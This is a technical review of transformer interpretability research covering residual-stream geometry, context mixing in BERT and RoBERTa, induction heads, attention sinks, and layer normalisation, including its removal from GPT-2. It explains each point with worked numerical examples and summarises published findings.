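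Guda's single-author preprint *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) looked for a division between information about the next word and everything else. It covers 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and uses one vector per prompt. Guda first separated the part of each vector that points along the predicted token's output vector. Guda then took the directions along which the rest varied most between prompts, and treated the thousands of other dimensions as a remainder.

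On prompts that called for a one-word answer, everything except the remainder had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, regardless of the model's width. Related prompts grouped together in those dimensions. The grouping was reversed in the remainder, but the models still needed the remainder to generate text.

Guda acknowledges that prompts should separate better along directions chosen because prompts differ along them, but argues that the method does not force the reversal in the remainder. If the result holds up, these models resemble the example of the two banks, because a small part of the vector groups prompts sensibly, while a distance computed over the whole vector mixes that part with a much larger one in which the grouping is reversed.

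### Whether contributions last

A contribution can remain in the sum but become too small to matter, though the vector changes little, at least from one sublayer to the next. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) ran 1,000 text samples through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the last token's vector before every sublayer. The correlation between a coordinate's values in successive recordings was typically above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and it rose with depth. Attention changed the vector less than the MLPs did.

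Small steps can still add up to a large change. If each step turned the vector by ten degrees, successive vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0.985, but after nine steps in the same direction the vector would be at right angles to the original.

The vector also grows longer with depth. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, its length increases by a factor of about 1.045 per layer for most of the depth, so it is nearly five times as long at layer 41 as at layer 5. A contribution from layer 5 keeps its own length if nothing cancels it, but sublayers read a normalised copy of the vector, and in the copy at layer 41 the contribution is only about a fifth as large as it was at layer 5.

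One explanation for this growth is that old information is hard to delete. To erase a contribution, a later layer would have to write its exact negative, but the normalised copy doesn't contain the contribution's original length. Writing new information at a greater length is easier. However, the premise that old information is hard to delete is not strictly true of every model. In some models from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the vector gets shorter over part of the depth, which can only happen if later layers cancel some of what earlier ones wrote.

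Lawson and colleagues tested whether contributions to the residual stream stay recognisable across layers. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at all layers of a model, so that each of the autoencoder's directions, or latents, had the same meaning at every layer. They expected a latent to switch on at some layer and then stay on. Over ten million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but for the single prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", most were active at only one layer.

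They computed the variance of the layer at which a latent was active. With all tokens pooled, a single latent's variance averaged 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents together, depending on the model. For one latent at one token, the variance was only about 1% to 10% of that latent's pooled variance. So a latent might be active at layer 4 for one token and at layer 9 for another, but it was seldom active at both layers for the same token.

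A model might encode the same information along different directions at different layers, which would hide any persistence. Lawson and colleagues checked for this with a "tuned lens", a set of trained linear maps that translate each layer's vectors into the coordinates of the last layer, and got broadly the same results. Another possible cause is the autoencoder, which kept only the 32 strongest latents for each vector. A contribution that stayed in the residual stream but shrank relative to newer ones could drop out of the top 32.

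The autoencoders also left 8% to 11% of the variance unexplained for Pythia models, and putting their reconstructions back into the model raised its next-token loss by 0.40 to 0.57. Even so, the finding is a problem for any method that gives a token one label across all layers, whether that label is a cluster or a direction. The labels that fit a token change from layer to layer, although its vector changes only gradually.

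### Additions that make tokens more alike

So far, addition has only made vectors more varied. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found the opposite effect for the tokens of a single prompt. They stacked the N token vectors of a prompt as the rows of a matrix Z, computed all the dot products between them, $K = ZZ^T$, and divided the eigenvalues of K by their sum to get shares $p_i$. The "prompt entropy" is then

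$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

It equals log N if all the vectors have the same length and are at right angles, and 0 if they all point the same way.

In Pythia models this entropy fell sharply in the middle layers, and the drop was greater in larger models and later in training. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout. When Skean and colleagues measured entropy at each step inside a layer, they found only mild compression in the outputs of normalisation, attention and the MLP. The marked drop came after those outputs were back in the residual stream. They conclude that the residual connections drive the compression, and suggest that these connections filter out noise.

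Adding much the same vector to every token makes the tokens' vectors more alike. For example, two vectors of length 1 at right angles have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding to each a shared vector of length 2, at right angles to both, raises their similarity to 4/5. If this happens across a prompt, its tokens form a tight group by cosine similarity. But the difference between the two vectors is unchanged, and a later layer can still use it. Low entropy is therefore evidence that a prompt's tokens have a lot in common, but only weak evidence that their centroid could replace them.

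The measure is also sensitive to length. If 100 token vectors are at right angles to each other, and 99 have length 1 while one has length 100, the long vector supplies 99% of the total squared length. The entropy is then about 0.1 instead of 4.6, although the other 99 vectors are as spread out as they could be. Ning and colleagues found that in both GPT-2 and LLaMA the vector at the first position is far longer than the rest in the middle layers. If the same is true of Pythia, part of the drop in entropy may come from one very long vector. That would also help to explain why the drop appears in the residual stream but not in the normalised copy, where the vectors have similar lengths.

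The compression does not seem to remove meaning. When Skean and colleagues used each layer's vectors for 32 tasks, such as classifying texts or grouping them by topic, a middle layer worked better than the last one in nearly every case. The middle layers may shrink the differences that matter least for such tasks.

### One term per sublayer, or one per variable

Adding a vector v to the residual stream at one layer doesn't simply add v, or something simple that depends on v, to every later layer, because the later terms of the sum depend on the earlier ones in nonlinear ways. In BERT, for example, Mickus and colleagues found that the best linear approximation of an MLP left 30% to 60% of the variance in its output unexplained. Researchers often call the residual stream linear and take this as a reason to expect the simpler effect, which Hewitt objects to in *How the Residual Stream is (Not)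 Linear*.

The final vector is still the sum of all the sublayer outputs, but Hewitt points out that this means very little, because the final vector in a network without residual connections is also a weighted sum of the layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 for the last layer and 0 for the others. Editing a model by adding vectors often works anyway, perhaps because residual connections make it easy for training to find additive solutions. In Hewitt's view, such methods need experimental evidence because the architecture doesn't justify them.

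The same objection applies to the argument against clusters. That argument holds only if the sum has one term per variable, but the architecture guarantees only one term per sublayer. Suppose an MLP learned four unrelated vectors, one for each combination of praise or criticism with singular or plural. Its output would still be a single term in the sum, but "praise" would have no direction of its own, and four centroids would describe the output perfectly.

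## How much context attention mixes into each token

Only attention adds information from other tokens to the residual stream. Without it, two occurrences of "bank" at the same position in different texts would have identical vectors at each layer. The vectors for a word should therefore stay close together in one cluster if attention adds little, and spread out with context if it adds a lot, perhaps forming clusters by sense.

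"Bank" is the fifth word in both "We walked along the bank" and "We borrowed from the bank", so its residual stream starts from the same vector $x_0$ in each. After the first attention sublayer the two streams are $x_0 + a$ and $x_0 + a'$, so they differ by exactly $a - a'$. Even a head that assigned the same weights in both sentences would produce different outputs, because the value vectors of "walked" and "borrowed" differ. The MLP then receives different inputs, and in the second layer the two "banks" have different queries, which can also change how the heads weight the other words.

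Part of $a - a'$ helps to separate rivers from loans. But attention copies whatever information improved predictions in training, and much of that information is unrelated to what a word means.

### The induction circuit

In the text "Nurse Okafor left early, so nobody asked Nurse", the next word is probably "Okafor". A model can predict this without any information about nurses, by finding the earlier "Nurse" and repeating the word that followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied attention heads that do this, called induction heads, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They define an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, gives high attention weight to the token that followed the current token last time and raises that token's score as the next token.

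A single head can't manage this alone. At the second "Nurse", it would need to give a high weight to "Okafor", but the embedding of "Okafor" contains nothing about nurses. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason why the mechanism takes two layers, since the two tokens initially share no information. Leaving out normalisation and position, it works like this:

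1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" gives nearly all its weight to the position just before the current one. Write e for an embedding and P for the product $W_O W_V$ of this head. The stream at "Okafor" now contains e(Okafor) + P e(Nurse), and the second term amounts to a note that the previous token was "Nurse".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "Nurse". Its key matrix picks out the P term at each earlier position, so the query matches the key at "Okafor".
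3. The induction head copies the identity of "Okafor" into the stream at the second "Nurse", and this raises the probability of "Okafor" as the next token.

The evidence that models rely on this circuit is strongest for small models. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In small models, switching off induction heads greatly reduced the benefit of context, which they measured as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational.

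Centroids lose information that this circuit needs. "Okafor" may name the same person after "Nurse" and after "Doctor", but one vector contains P e(Nurse) and the other P e(Doctor). Replacing both with the centroid for "Okafor" averages this term over every word that comes before the name, so the induction head no longer has a clear match. Keeping the information would require a centroid for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The original transformer's vocabulary of 37,000 gives about 1.4 billion such pairs, although most never occur.

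Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found "concept-level" induction heads, which attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy the whole word. These heads also matter for translating words. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. So attention moves information about both meaning and word forms, along at least partly separate routes.

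### Splitting a vector into token and context

The size of these effects is harder to establish than their existence. Attention weights are the obvious measure, but they leave out the lengths of the value vectors and the residual connection. If 3% of the attention weight for "bank" is on itself and 97% is on other words, its new vector is not necessarily 97% context.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when a text has more tokens than an attention head has dimensions, typically 64, infinitely many sets of attention weights give the same output. Some value vectors are then linear combinations of others, so weight can shift between them without changing the output.

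Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues instead measured the vectors that each token contributes, in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021). They studied BERT and its close relative RoBERTa. Both models are post-norm, so a block of attention, residual connection and normalisation outputs $\text{LayerNorm}(x_i + \text{Attn}_i)$ at position $i$.

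The attention output is a sum over tokens. If $f_h(x) = W_O^h (W_V^h x + b_V^h)$ is the vector that head h would copy from a token (including a learned constant $b_V^h$), then

$$\text{Attn}_i = \sum_j \sum_h \alpha_{ij}^h f_h(x_j)$$

(A final constant is left out here.) The residual connection adds one more term, $x_i$. Normalisation doesn't prevent further splitting, because for a given input it divides every term by the same number, the standard deviation of the whole sum. Call the whole sum y, its standard deviation s(y), and the mean of the entries of any term v by the name m(v). LayerNorm then turns each term v into

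$$g(v) = \gamma \odot \frac{v - m(v)}{s(y)}$$

and the results add up to the block's output, apart from the constant shift β. No approximation is involved. Kobayashi and colleagues then sorted the terms into two vectors:

$$\text{context}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} g\Big(\sum_h \alpha_{ij}^h f_h(x_j)\Big), \qquad \text{own}_i = g(x_i) + g\Big(\sum_h \alpha_{ii}^h f_h(x_i)\Big)$$

The token's own part has two terms because a token can also attend to itself. The context-mixing ratio compares the lengths of the two vectors:

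$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{context}_i \rVert}{\lVert \text{context}_i \rVert + \lVert \text{own}_i \rVert}$$

If the own part has length 4 and the context part length 1, the ratio is 20%.

They computed this for every token and layer in 32 masked language models, meaning models that learn by filling in hidden words. These were BERT in several sizes, 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, and RoBERTa in two sizes. The texts came from four datasets: Wikipedia, film reviews, news, and a collection covering ten genres. On Wikipedia, the mean ratio fell each time they included more of the block:

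| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention, with vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention and residual connection, with vector lengths | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Earlier work had assumed that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, which would give about 48%.

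The figure of 97.1% is not very informative about BERT, because the Wikipedia samples averaged 122 tokens and a head that weighted all of them equally would give over 99% of its weight to other tokens. The final figure does not depend on text length in this way. It was 18.5% for the film reviews, which averaged 25 tokens, and it varied little between the 25 copies of BERT-base.

The mixing ratio varies with model size. It averaged 37% in BERT-tiny, which has two layers, and 15% in BERT-large, which has 24. For individual tokens in BERT-base, it ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%.

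### Why attention adds so little

Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons why attention's output is short compared with the vector it is added to. The first is that the value and output matrices tend to shrink vectors. For random inputs, they estimated that these matrices multiply a vector's length by 0.88 on average in BERT-base and by 1.86 in BERT-tiny, which is consistent with BERT-tiny's higher mixing ratio. RoBERTa-base does not fit this pattern, because its matrices multiply length by 1.30 but its mixing ratio is lower than BERT-base's.

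The other reason is that heads often give their largest weights to tokens whose value vectors are short, which means much of the weight has little effect. Normalisation reduces the ratio a little further in most of the models, probably because the learned scale γ shrinks the entries where attention's output is large. In RoBERTa-large the ratio barely changes (19.8% before normalisation, 19.7% after).

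The training task may also matter. BERT learns to restore the words of its input, and most of those words are visible, so preserving them helps with the task. In the middle and later layers, the ratio was 19% to 30% at positions where the word was hidden, compared with 15% to 20% overall. A model that predicts the next token has to produce an unseen word at every position, so it might mix in more context, but Kobayashi and colleagues did not test such a model.

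Rare words in BERT-base also took in less context than common ones such as "the". The smallest BERT models showed the opposite pattern.

### Word identity persists while context accumulates

A ratio of 18.8% means that the token's own part is about 4.3 times as long as the context part. If the two are at right angles, the block turns the vector about 13 degrees away from the token's own part. If two occurrences of "bank" entered the first block with identical vectors and received unrelated context parts of this size, they would leave it with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. "Film" and "movie" would enter with different vectors, and a small addition of context would not by itself make them similar. We should therefore expect vectors in early layers to group by word more readily than by meaning.

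Brunner and colleagues tested how well a word's identity survives through the layers of BERT-base. They ran 408 sentence pairs through the model and trained a linear map from each layer's vectors back to the input vectors. They checked whether each mapped vector was closer to its own input than to any other token's input in the same text. At the last layer, it was for 93% of tokens. Without the trained map, vectors stayed close to their own inputs up to about the fourth layer, after which the success rate fell steadily.

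So "film" and "movie" remain distinguishable up to the output, but they may be close together, because a linear map can pick out a small component, as the dot product did in the example of the two banks. The test was also fairly easy, with an average of 58 candidates per text instead of the whole vocabulary. The word's identity also need not be stored in the original embedding. Mickus and colleagues found that little of that embedding is left in BERT's final vector, so later layers must encode much of the information about the word differently.

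Context builds up from layer to layer, so the token's own part at layer 6 already includes what five earlier blocks added to "bank". If each of BERT-base's 12 blocks kept 81.2% of what it received, only about 8% of the final vector would come from the token itself. This calculation is crude because vector lengths don't combine like shares, the MLPs transform the vectors between attention steps, and information about a token can return to it through its neighbours.

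Brunner and colleagues measured the cumulative effect another way, using gradients. For each vector, they computed how much it would change if each input token changed slightly, and took each token's share of the total. The median share of the vector's own input token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth.

These numbers look much lower than Kobayashi and colleagues' ratio would suggest, particularly after one layer, but the two methods count differently. Kobayashi and colleagues add up the context vectors before measuring their length, so opposing contributions cancel. Brunner and colleagues add up the sizes of the individual effects, so even tiny effects from 57 other tokens make a large total. A share of 30.6% means the token itself has about 25 times the influence of an average other token. By the last layer this has fallen to about seven times,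 and for 30% of tokens another token has the largest influence.

In BERT, a word usually remains the largest single influence on its own vector, but the rest of the text combined comes to have more influence than the word itself. A centroid for the word would keep the word's own contribution and average away most of what the context added.

### What length leaves out

Vector length is only a proxy for influence, because a later layer may depend on a small entry, as in the "was" and "were" example.

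*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) converts GPT-2's intermediate vectors into next-token probabilities by applying the model's final step early. For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", a single attention block raised the probability of "Tokyo" from under 1% to 25%. The two heads with the longest output vectors in that block corresponded to the words "Yamato", an old name for Japan, and "cities". Over 100 factual prompts, only the few heads with the longest outputs had much in common with the output of their block, and these heads varied from prompt to prompt. The average amount of context that attention mixes in, taken over all tokens and layers, can therefore be low even when a few heads' outputs determine the answer.

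The 2021 figures also cover one attention block at a time, leave out the MLPs, and come only from masked language models. Later work has filled some of these gaps.

In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis to the MLPs. An MLP's input already mixes information from several tokens, and the MLP can strengthen some of these contributions and weaken others. Because the MLP is nonlinear, its output doesn't split simply by token, so they used a gradient-based method to divide it among the tokens. They tested 11 masked language models and two small decoder-only models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, which predict the next token under a causal mask. In both BERT and GPT-2, the MLPs strengthened links between the pieces of one word and between the words of a fixed expression. The residual connection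 and the next normalisation then cancelled most of the change. In most layers, the vector that bypassed the MLP was more than twice as long as the MLP's output. This suggests that including the MLPs doesn't overturn the 2021 findings, but the study reports changes in the pattern of contributions and gives no new mixing ratio.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced Value Zeroing, a method that doesn't rely on vector lengths. It sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the other tokens' representations change. The paper evaluated the method only on BERT-like models and acknowledges that no gold standard exists for checking such scores. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) applied it to GPT-2 as well, using texts with several cues to a person's gender. BERT drew mainly on the first cue when it built the vector for a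 hidden pronoun, but GPT-2 did not depend on the first cue. The context that reaches a token can therefore differ between the two types of model, so BERT's numbers may not apply to GPT-2.

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) gives a rough measure of context across the whole depth of GPT-2 Medium, a decoder-only model. The token's embedding had a length of about 3.1, while the length of everything added to it grew from 6.3 near the start to 9.7 near the end. Balogh calls the added part "contextual" and concludes that context increasingly dominates. But the added part includes the output of the MLPs, much of which depends on the token itself, so these lengths overstate the context. Balogh also describes the MLP inputs as normalised, in which case the embedding and the added part may not be on the same scale. These figures, from a single-author preprint, are best taken as a sign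 that the embedding alone is a small part of the vector in GPT-2, as it is in BERT.

Balogh also tested directly whether clusters could predict at which tokens a linear function could stand in for an MLP. K-means sorted 15,000 vectors into 20 clusters, but no cluster gave a consistent yes or no answer about whether the replacement would work. In the last layer, a classifier with access to the whole vector did no better, so the failure may be due to the prediction task rather than the clusters.

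### Attention sinks

Many heads in large models put most of their weight on the first token of the text, which is often a marker for the beginning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks limit how much information attention mixes between tokens.

A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy can't give every token a weight of zero. But it can put most of its weight on a token with a short value vector. Suppose one token's value vector has length 0.1 and all the others have length 1. If a head gives that token 95% of its weight, its output is no longer than 0.145, so it barely changes the residual stream.

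The first token suits this purpose because, under a causal mask, it can attend only to itself, so a marker in that position has the same vector in every text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens, even though its vector in the residual stream is very long. Its keys still receive high attention weights because they point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

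Barbero and colleagues show one such head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head gives that token a high weight and copies a long vector from it. Otherwise it attends to the marker, which has the shortest value vector in the text, and adds almost nothing.

To connect sinks with mixing across all layers, they derived an upper bound on how much a small change to token i at the input can affect token j after L layers:

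$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_2 k_1}\, \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1 i}$$

A path is a chain of positions $i, k_1, \dots, k_{L-1}, j$ that information could travel through, one step per layer. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the sum of all heads' attention weights for that step, plus a term for the residual connection if the position stays the same. The constant $C$ limits how much any one layer can amplify a change. Attention weight that goes to the sink doesn't count toward any other path, so the bound falls. The bound treats attention weights as fixed, although changing a token in a real model would also change them.

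Barbero and colleagues then made small edits to prompts for Gemma 7B, such as replacing "greatest" with "best", and tracked how far the change spread to other tokens. It spread much further without the marker at the start of the prompt. As addition problems grew longer, the tokens' final vectors also stayed further from their average when the marker was present. Sinks may therefore help prevent all tokens from ending up with nearly the same vector, as theory predicts they would under repeated attention alone.

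Besides increasing mixing, removing the marker can also impair the model more generally. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with a marker always in first place, and removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so the model had more or less stopped working. Gemma may be similarly impaired without its marker, which could account for some of the extra spread.

Their comparisons between intact models avoid this problem. The researchers trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text but with different context lengths. Sinks were almost absent at a length of 128 tokens and much more common at longer ones, as expected if longer texts create more mixing for sinks to limit. Sinks were also more common in larger models. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their weight on average was 46% in the model with 8 billion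 parameters, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion. These trends fit the explanation, but they don't rule out others, such as larger models having more specialised heads that are rarely needed.

When heads are idle on most tokens, each token's vector gets a lot of context from a few heads and little from the rest. A single head like the apostrophe head could sort tokens neatly into two groups, those it writes to and those it doesn't. But Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and if just 20 of them switched on and off independently, they could produce about a million groups, as with the 20 yes/no features.

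## What layer normalisation does to the vector, and what happens without it

In a pre-norm model, each sublayer works on a normalised copy of the residual stream. Normalisation turns some vectors that are far apart in the stream into identical inputs, so a list of clusters has fewer states to cover. But it also makes the strength of each feature in the copy depend on all the other features, which gives the list more states to cover.

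### From a vector to a point on a sphere

Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, restate LayerNorm as three geometric steps. Write **1** for the vector whose entries all equal 1. Leaving the learned scale and shift aside, LayerNorm

1. removes the part of the vector that lies along **1**,
2. divides what remains by its length, and
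3. multiplies the result by √d.

This is the same calculation as subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The mean of the entries is μ = (x · **1**)/d, and because **1** has length √d, the vector μ**1** is exactly the projection of x onto **1**. The standard deviation σ is the length of what remains, divided by √d. So

$$\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x_\perp}{\lVert x_\perp \rVert}, \qquad x_\perp = x - \mu\mathbf{1}$$

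For the earlier example, (2, 4, 6, 8), the remainder is (−3, −1, 1, 3), which has length 4.47. Multiplying it by √4/4.47 gives (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34), as before.

Before the learned scale and shift, every output of layer normalisation has length √d and entries that sum to zero, so the outputs lie on a sphere within a flat slice of the space. With three entries per vector, that sphere is a circle. The scale γ stretches the sphere along the coordinate axes into an ellipsoid, and the shift β moves it, as *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) describes. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so before scaling its outputs can lie anywhere on the full sphere.

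The stretching can change which vectors are close. Under RMSNorm, the division leaves (1, 1) and (1, −1) unchanged, at right angles to each other. Multiplying by γ = (3, 1) turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.8.

Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models and recorded every vector before and after normalisation. These are the lengths at the normalisation before attention, averaged over layers and shown with their standard deviations:

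| Model | Length before | Longest before | Length after | Longest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 237 ± 37 | 7,186 | 21.4 ± 0.5 | 37 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 216 ± 25 | 3,119 | 79.7 ± 1.6 | 134 |
| Llama-2-7B | 44 ± 20 | 3,288 | 26.2 ± 0.6 | 38 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 ± 3 | 549 | 29.5 ± 0.6 | 46 |

Without γ and β, every length in the "after" column would be exactly √d, which is 40 for GPT-2 XL and 64 for the others. Even with them, the lengths vary by only about 2%. Normalisation also turns the vectors, by an average of 11 to 53 degrees depending on the model and the sublayer. In the two Llama models, which use RMSNorm, the turning must come from γ, because dividing a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction.

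The first step, subtracting the mean, removed little, because in six of the seven models the vectors were already almost perpendicular to **1** on average. In GPT-2 XL, the exception, the average angle was 101 degrees, but the part along **1** still made up only about 4% of a typical vector's squared length. This supports Zhang and Sennrich's suspicion that this step contributes little.

LayerNorm removes the mean and length of each token's vector from the copy, and γ and β can't restore them because they are the same for every token. This removes only two numbers out of 1,600 in GPT-2 XL, and two out of 4,096 in the larger models. Losing them hardly reduces the variety of the vectors unless much of that variety was in their length.

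### Vectors that differ only in length

If a token's vector is V in one text and kV in another, where k is a positive number, normalisation gives the next sublayer the same input in both cases. The match is slightly inexact because models add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) from the earlier example are 5 apart, but RMSNorm maps both to (0.85, 1.13). A clustering method that uses Euclidean distance on the raw stream might separate them, even though the MLP that follows receives practically the same input for both.

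In a pre-norm model, this merger lasts for only one sublayer. Suppose the MLP receives the same input for both vectors and adds (4, −3) to each stream. The results are (7, 1) and (10, 5), which point in different directions, and the next normalisation maps them to (1.40, 0.20) and (1.26, 0.63). The same update turns a longer vector less, so the original difference in length has become a difference in direction. In a post-norm model, normalisation acts on the stream itself, so the two vectors would stay merged.

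The loss of length is also relevant to a debate about what the natural units of a network are. Each hidden neuron in an MLP with ReLU switches on or off at a flat boundary in the input space, and these boundaries divide the space into regions. Within each region, the MLP is just a matrix multiplication plus a constant. A vector that gets longer without changing direction might cross several regions, which would make it hard to assign that direction a single meaning.

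Normalisation removes the effect of the vector's length. For example, without normalisation, a neuron that switches on when the first entry of its input exceeds 2 is off for (1, 1) and on for (3, 3). RMSNorm turns both vectors into (1, 1), so the neuron is off for both. Every point on a ray from the origin therefore falls in the same region, which makes each region of the stream a bundle of rays, like a cone. A cluster is usually a patch at a particular distance from the origin.

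The argument covers only changes in length. Adding a second feature turns the vector and can move it into another cone, so a direction's effect may depend on what else the vector contains. Crossing a boundary between cones may not matter much, though. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved step by step from one prompt's vector to another's after the first layer and tracked the model's output. The output barely changed within regions that appeared much larger than the ones ReLU creates, but changed sharply at their edges.

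### One divisor for every feature

Dividing by length also links features that would otherwise be separate. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, start from the induction circuit, whose early head has to find the previous token. For that it needs only each token's position. Write the token's vector as a sum of parts, for its position, its own identity and the identity of the token before it:

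$$x = x_{\text{pos}} + x_{\text{type}} + x_{\text{prev}}$$

If the parts occupy separate subspaces, some matrix P keeps the position and removes everything else, so that $Px = x_{\text{pos}}$. But the head receives x divided by its length (times a constant and γ, omitted here), and the same matrix gives

$$P\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert} = \frac{x_{\text{pos}}}{\lVert x_{\text{pos}} + x_{\text{type}} + x_{\text{prev}} \rVert}$$

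The parts that P removes from the numerator remain in the denominator. For example, if the position part has length 3 and everything else is at right angles to it with length 4, the whole vector has length 5 and the head receives a position signal of length 3/5 = 0.60. If everything else has length 7.2 instead, the whole vector has length 7.8 and the signal falls to 0.38, although the position part hasn't changed.

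A weaker signal can make a head attend to the wrong token. Suppose the previous token's key matches the head's query perfectly, but its signal is 0.38. Another token's key matches only 80% as well, but its signal is 0.60. Their scores are proportional to 0.38 and 0.48, so a head that gives nearly all its weight to the highest score would copy from the wrong token. Menary and colleagues call this circuit collapse. The length of the vector that supplies the query can't cause it, because that length scales all of the head's scores equally.

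They prove that a pre-norm model can keep such features fully separate only if each feature's part of the vector has a constant length, so that its possible values lie on a sphere, and the spheres of different features are at right angles to each other. The whole vector then always has the same length, so the shared divisor is constant.

The 20 yes/no features from earlier break this condition. If each feature's direction has length 1, a vector with four "yes" features has length 2, and each of those features reaches the next sublayer at strength 0.50. With 16 "yes" features, the vector has length 4 and each feature arrives at strength 0.25. A model could satisfy the condition by writing every "no" as the opposite direction instead of as zero. All vectors would then have length √20, and each feature would reach the next sublayer at strength 0.22. Superposition is incompatible with the condition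 because its directions overlap.

Because normalisation divides every part of a vector by the same number, replacing a cluster's members with their centroid also strengthens the feature they share. Suppose the members all have the same position part of length 3, along with other parts of length 4 that point in many directions and cancel in the average. After normalisation, each member gives the next head a position signal of 0.60. The centroid contains only the position part, so its signal is 1.00, which is two thirds stronger. Stretching the centroid to length 5 first wouldn't help, since normalisation would divide by the new length. The distortion is small when the clusters are tight. If the centroid accounts for 90% of its members' squared length, the signal is about 5% too strong.

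### Normalising after the matrices

One remedy, QKV-norm, multiplies the raw stream by the query, key and value matrices first and then normalises the resulting vectors. In the example, the head would isolate the position part and divide it by its own length, so the signal would be 1 whatever the other features are. Menary and colleagues show that features then need only be linearly independent, a much weaker condition than orthogonal spheres.

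They trained small transformers of both kinds on addition problems and measured how many tokens each predicted correctly:

| Test problems | Pre-norm | QKV-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| New kind, intermediate complexity | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| New kind, higher complexity | 66.7% | 46.8% |

QKV-norm did worse, which suggests that the shared divisor is not a serious handicap. If it were, QKV-norm should have done better, particularly on unfamiliar problems. Menary and colleagues infer that QKV-norm learned solutions less suited to the task.

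The theory also predicts that a pre-norm model will learn to keep its vectors at similar lengths. In the main pre-norm model, 90% of the vectors, weighted by the attention they received, had lengths within 20% of the median. The spread was much wider with QKV-norm, though the two spreads were closer in one variant of the experiment. Even a 20% variation in length means the same feature can reach a head at anything from 0.83 to 1.25 times its typical strength.

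Adding 1% random noise to the lengths of the trained model's queries, keys and values at every layer lowered its accuracy by at least 10%. Most of the damage came from heads that spread their attention weight over several tokens. Heads that put at least 95% of their weight on one token were stable. At 11% noise, only about 1% of these attention patterns switched to a different token. In two other versions of the model, 1% switched at noise levels of 7.5% and 5.5%.

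This noise was artificial and independent of the features. In a trained model, the features themselves cause the differences in length, and training can compensate for combinations that occur often. Menary and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only how a small model would respond if features interfered with each other in this way, and didn't observe such interference.

### Removing normalisation from GPT-2

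If the sphere and the shared divisor were essential, a language model should fail without them. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed every LayerNorm from four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each one with

$$\text{FakeLN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\bar\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the same number for every token. With a constant divisor, the whole step can merge into the neighbouring weight matrices. A position part of length 3 now reaches a head at the same strength whatever else the vector contains, and V and kV are different inputs.

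Making this change everywhere at once ruins the model. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, tried it on the smallest GPT-2, and further training could not bring the loss below 20, compared with about 3 for the original. A gradual approach worked, and Baroni and colleagues refined it for the larger models:

1. Fine-tune the intact model briefly on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data.
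2. Replace the normalisation before the first layer's MLP, using the current average standard deviation as $\bar\sigma$. Train for a fixed number of steps so that the loss can recover, then move on to the next layer's MLP.
3. Do the same for the attention sublayers, treating the copy that feeds the queries and keys separately from the copy that feeds the values.
4. Replace the final normalisation, just before the model scores the next token.

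They also added a term to the training loss that penalises differences between tokens' standard deviations at the final normalisation. An early version of the method without this penalty worked only for the smallest model. The whole process took between 300 and 800 training steps. Training runs failed most often while the normalisation for the values was being replaced.

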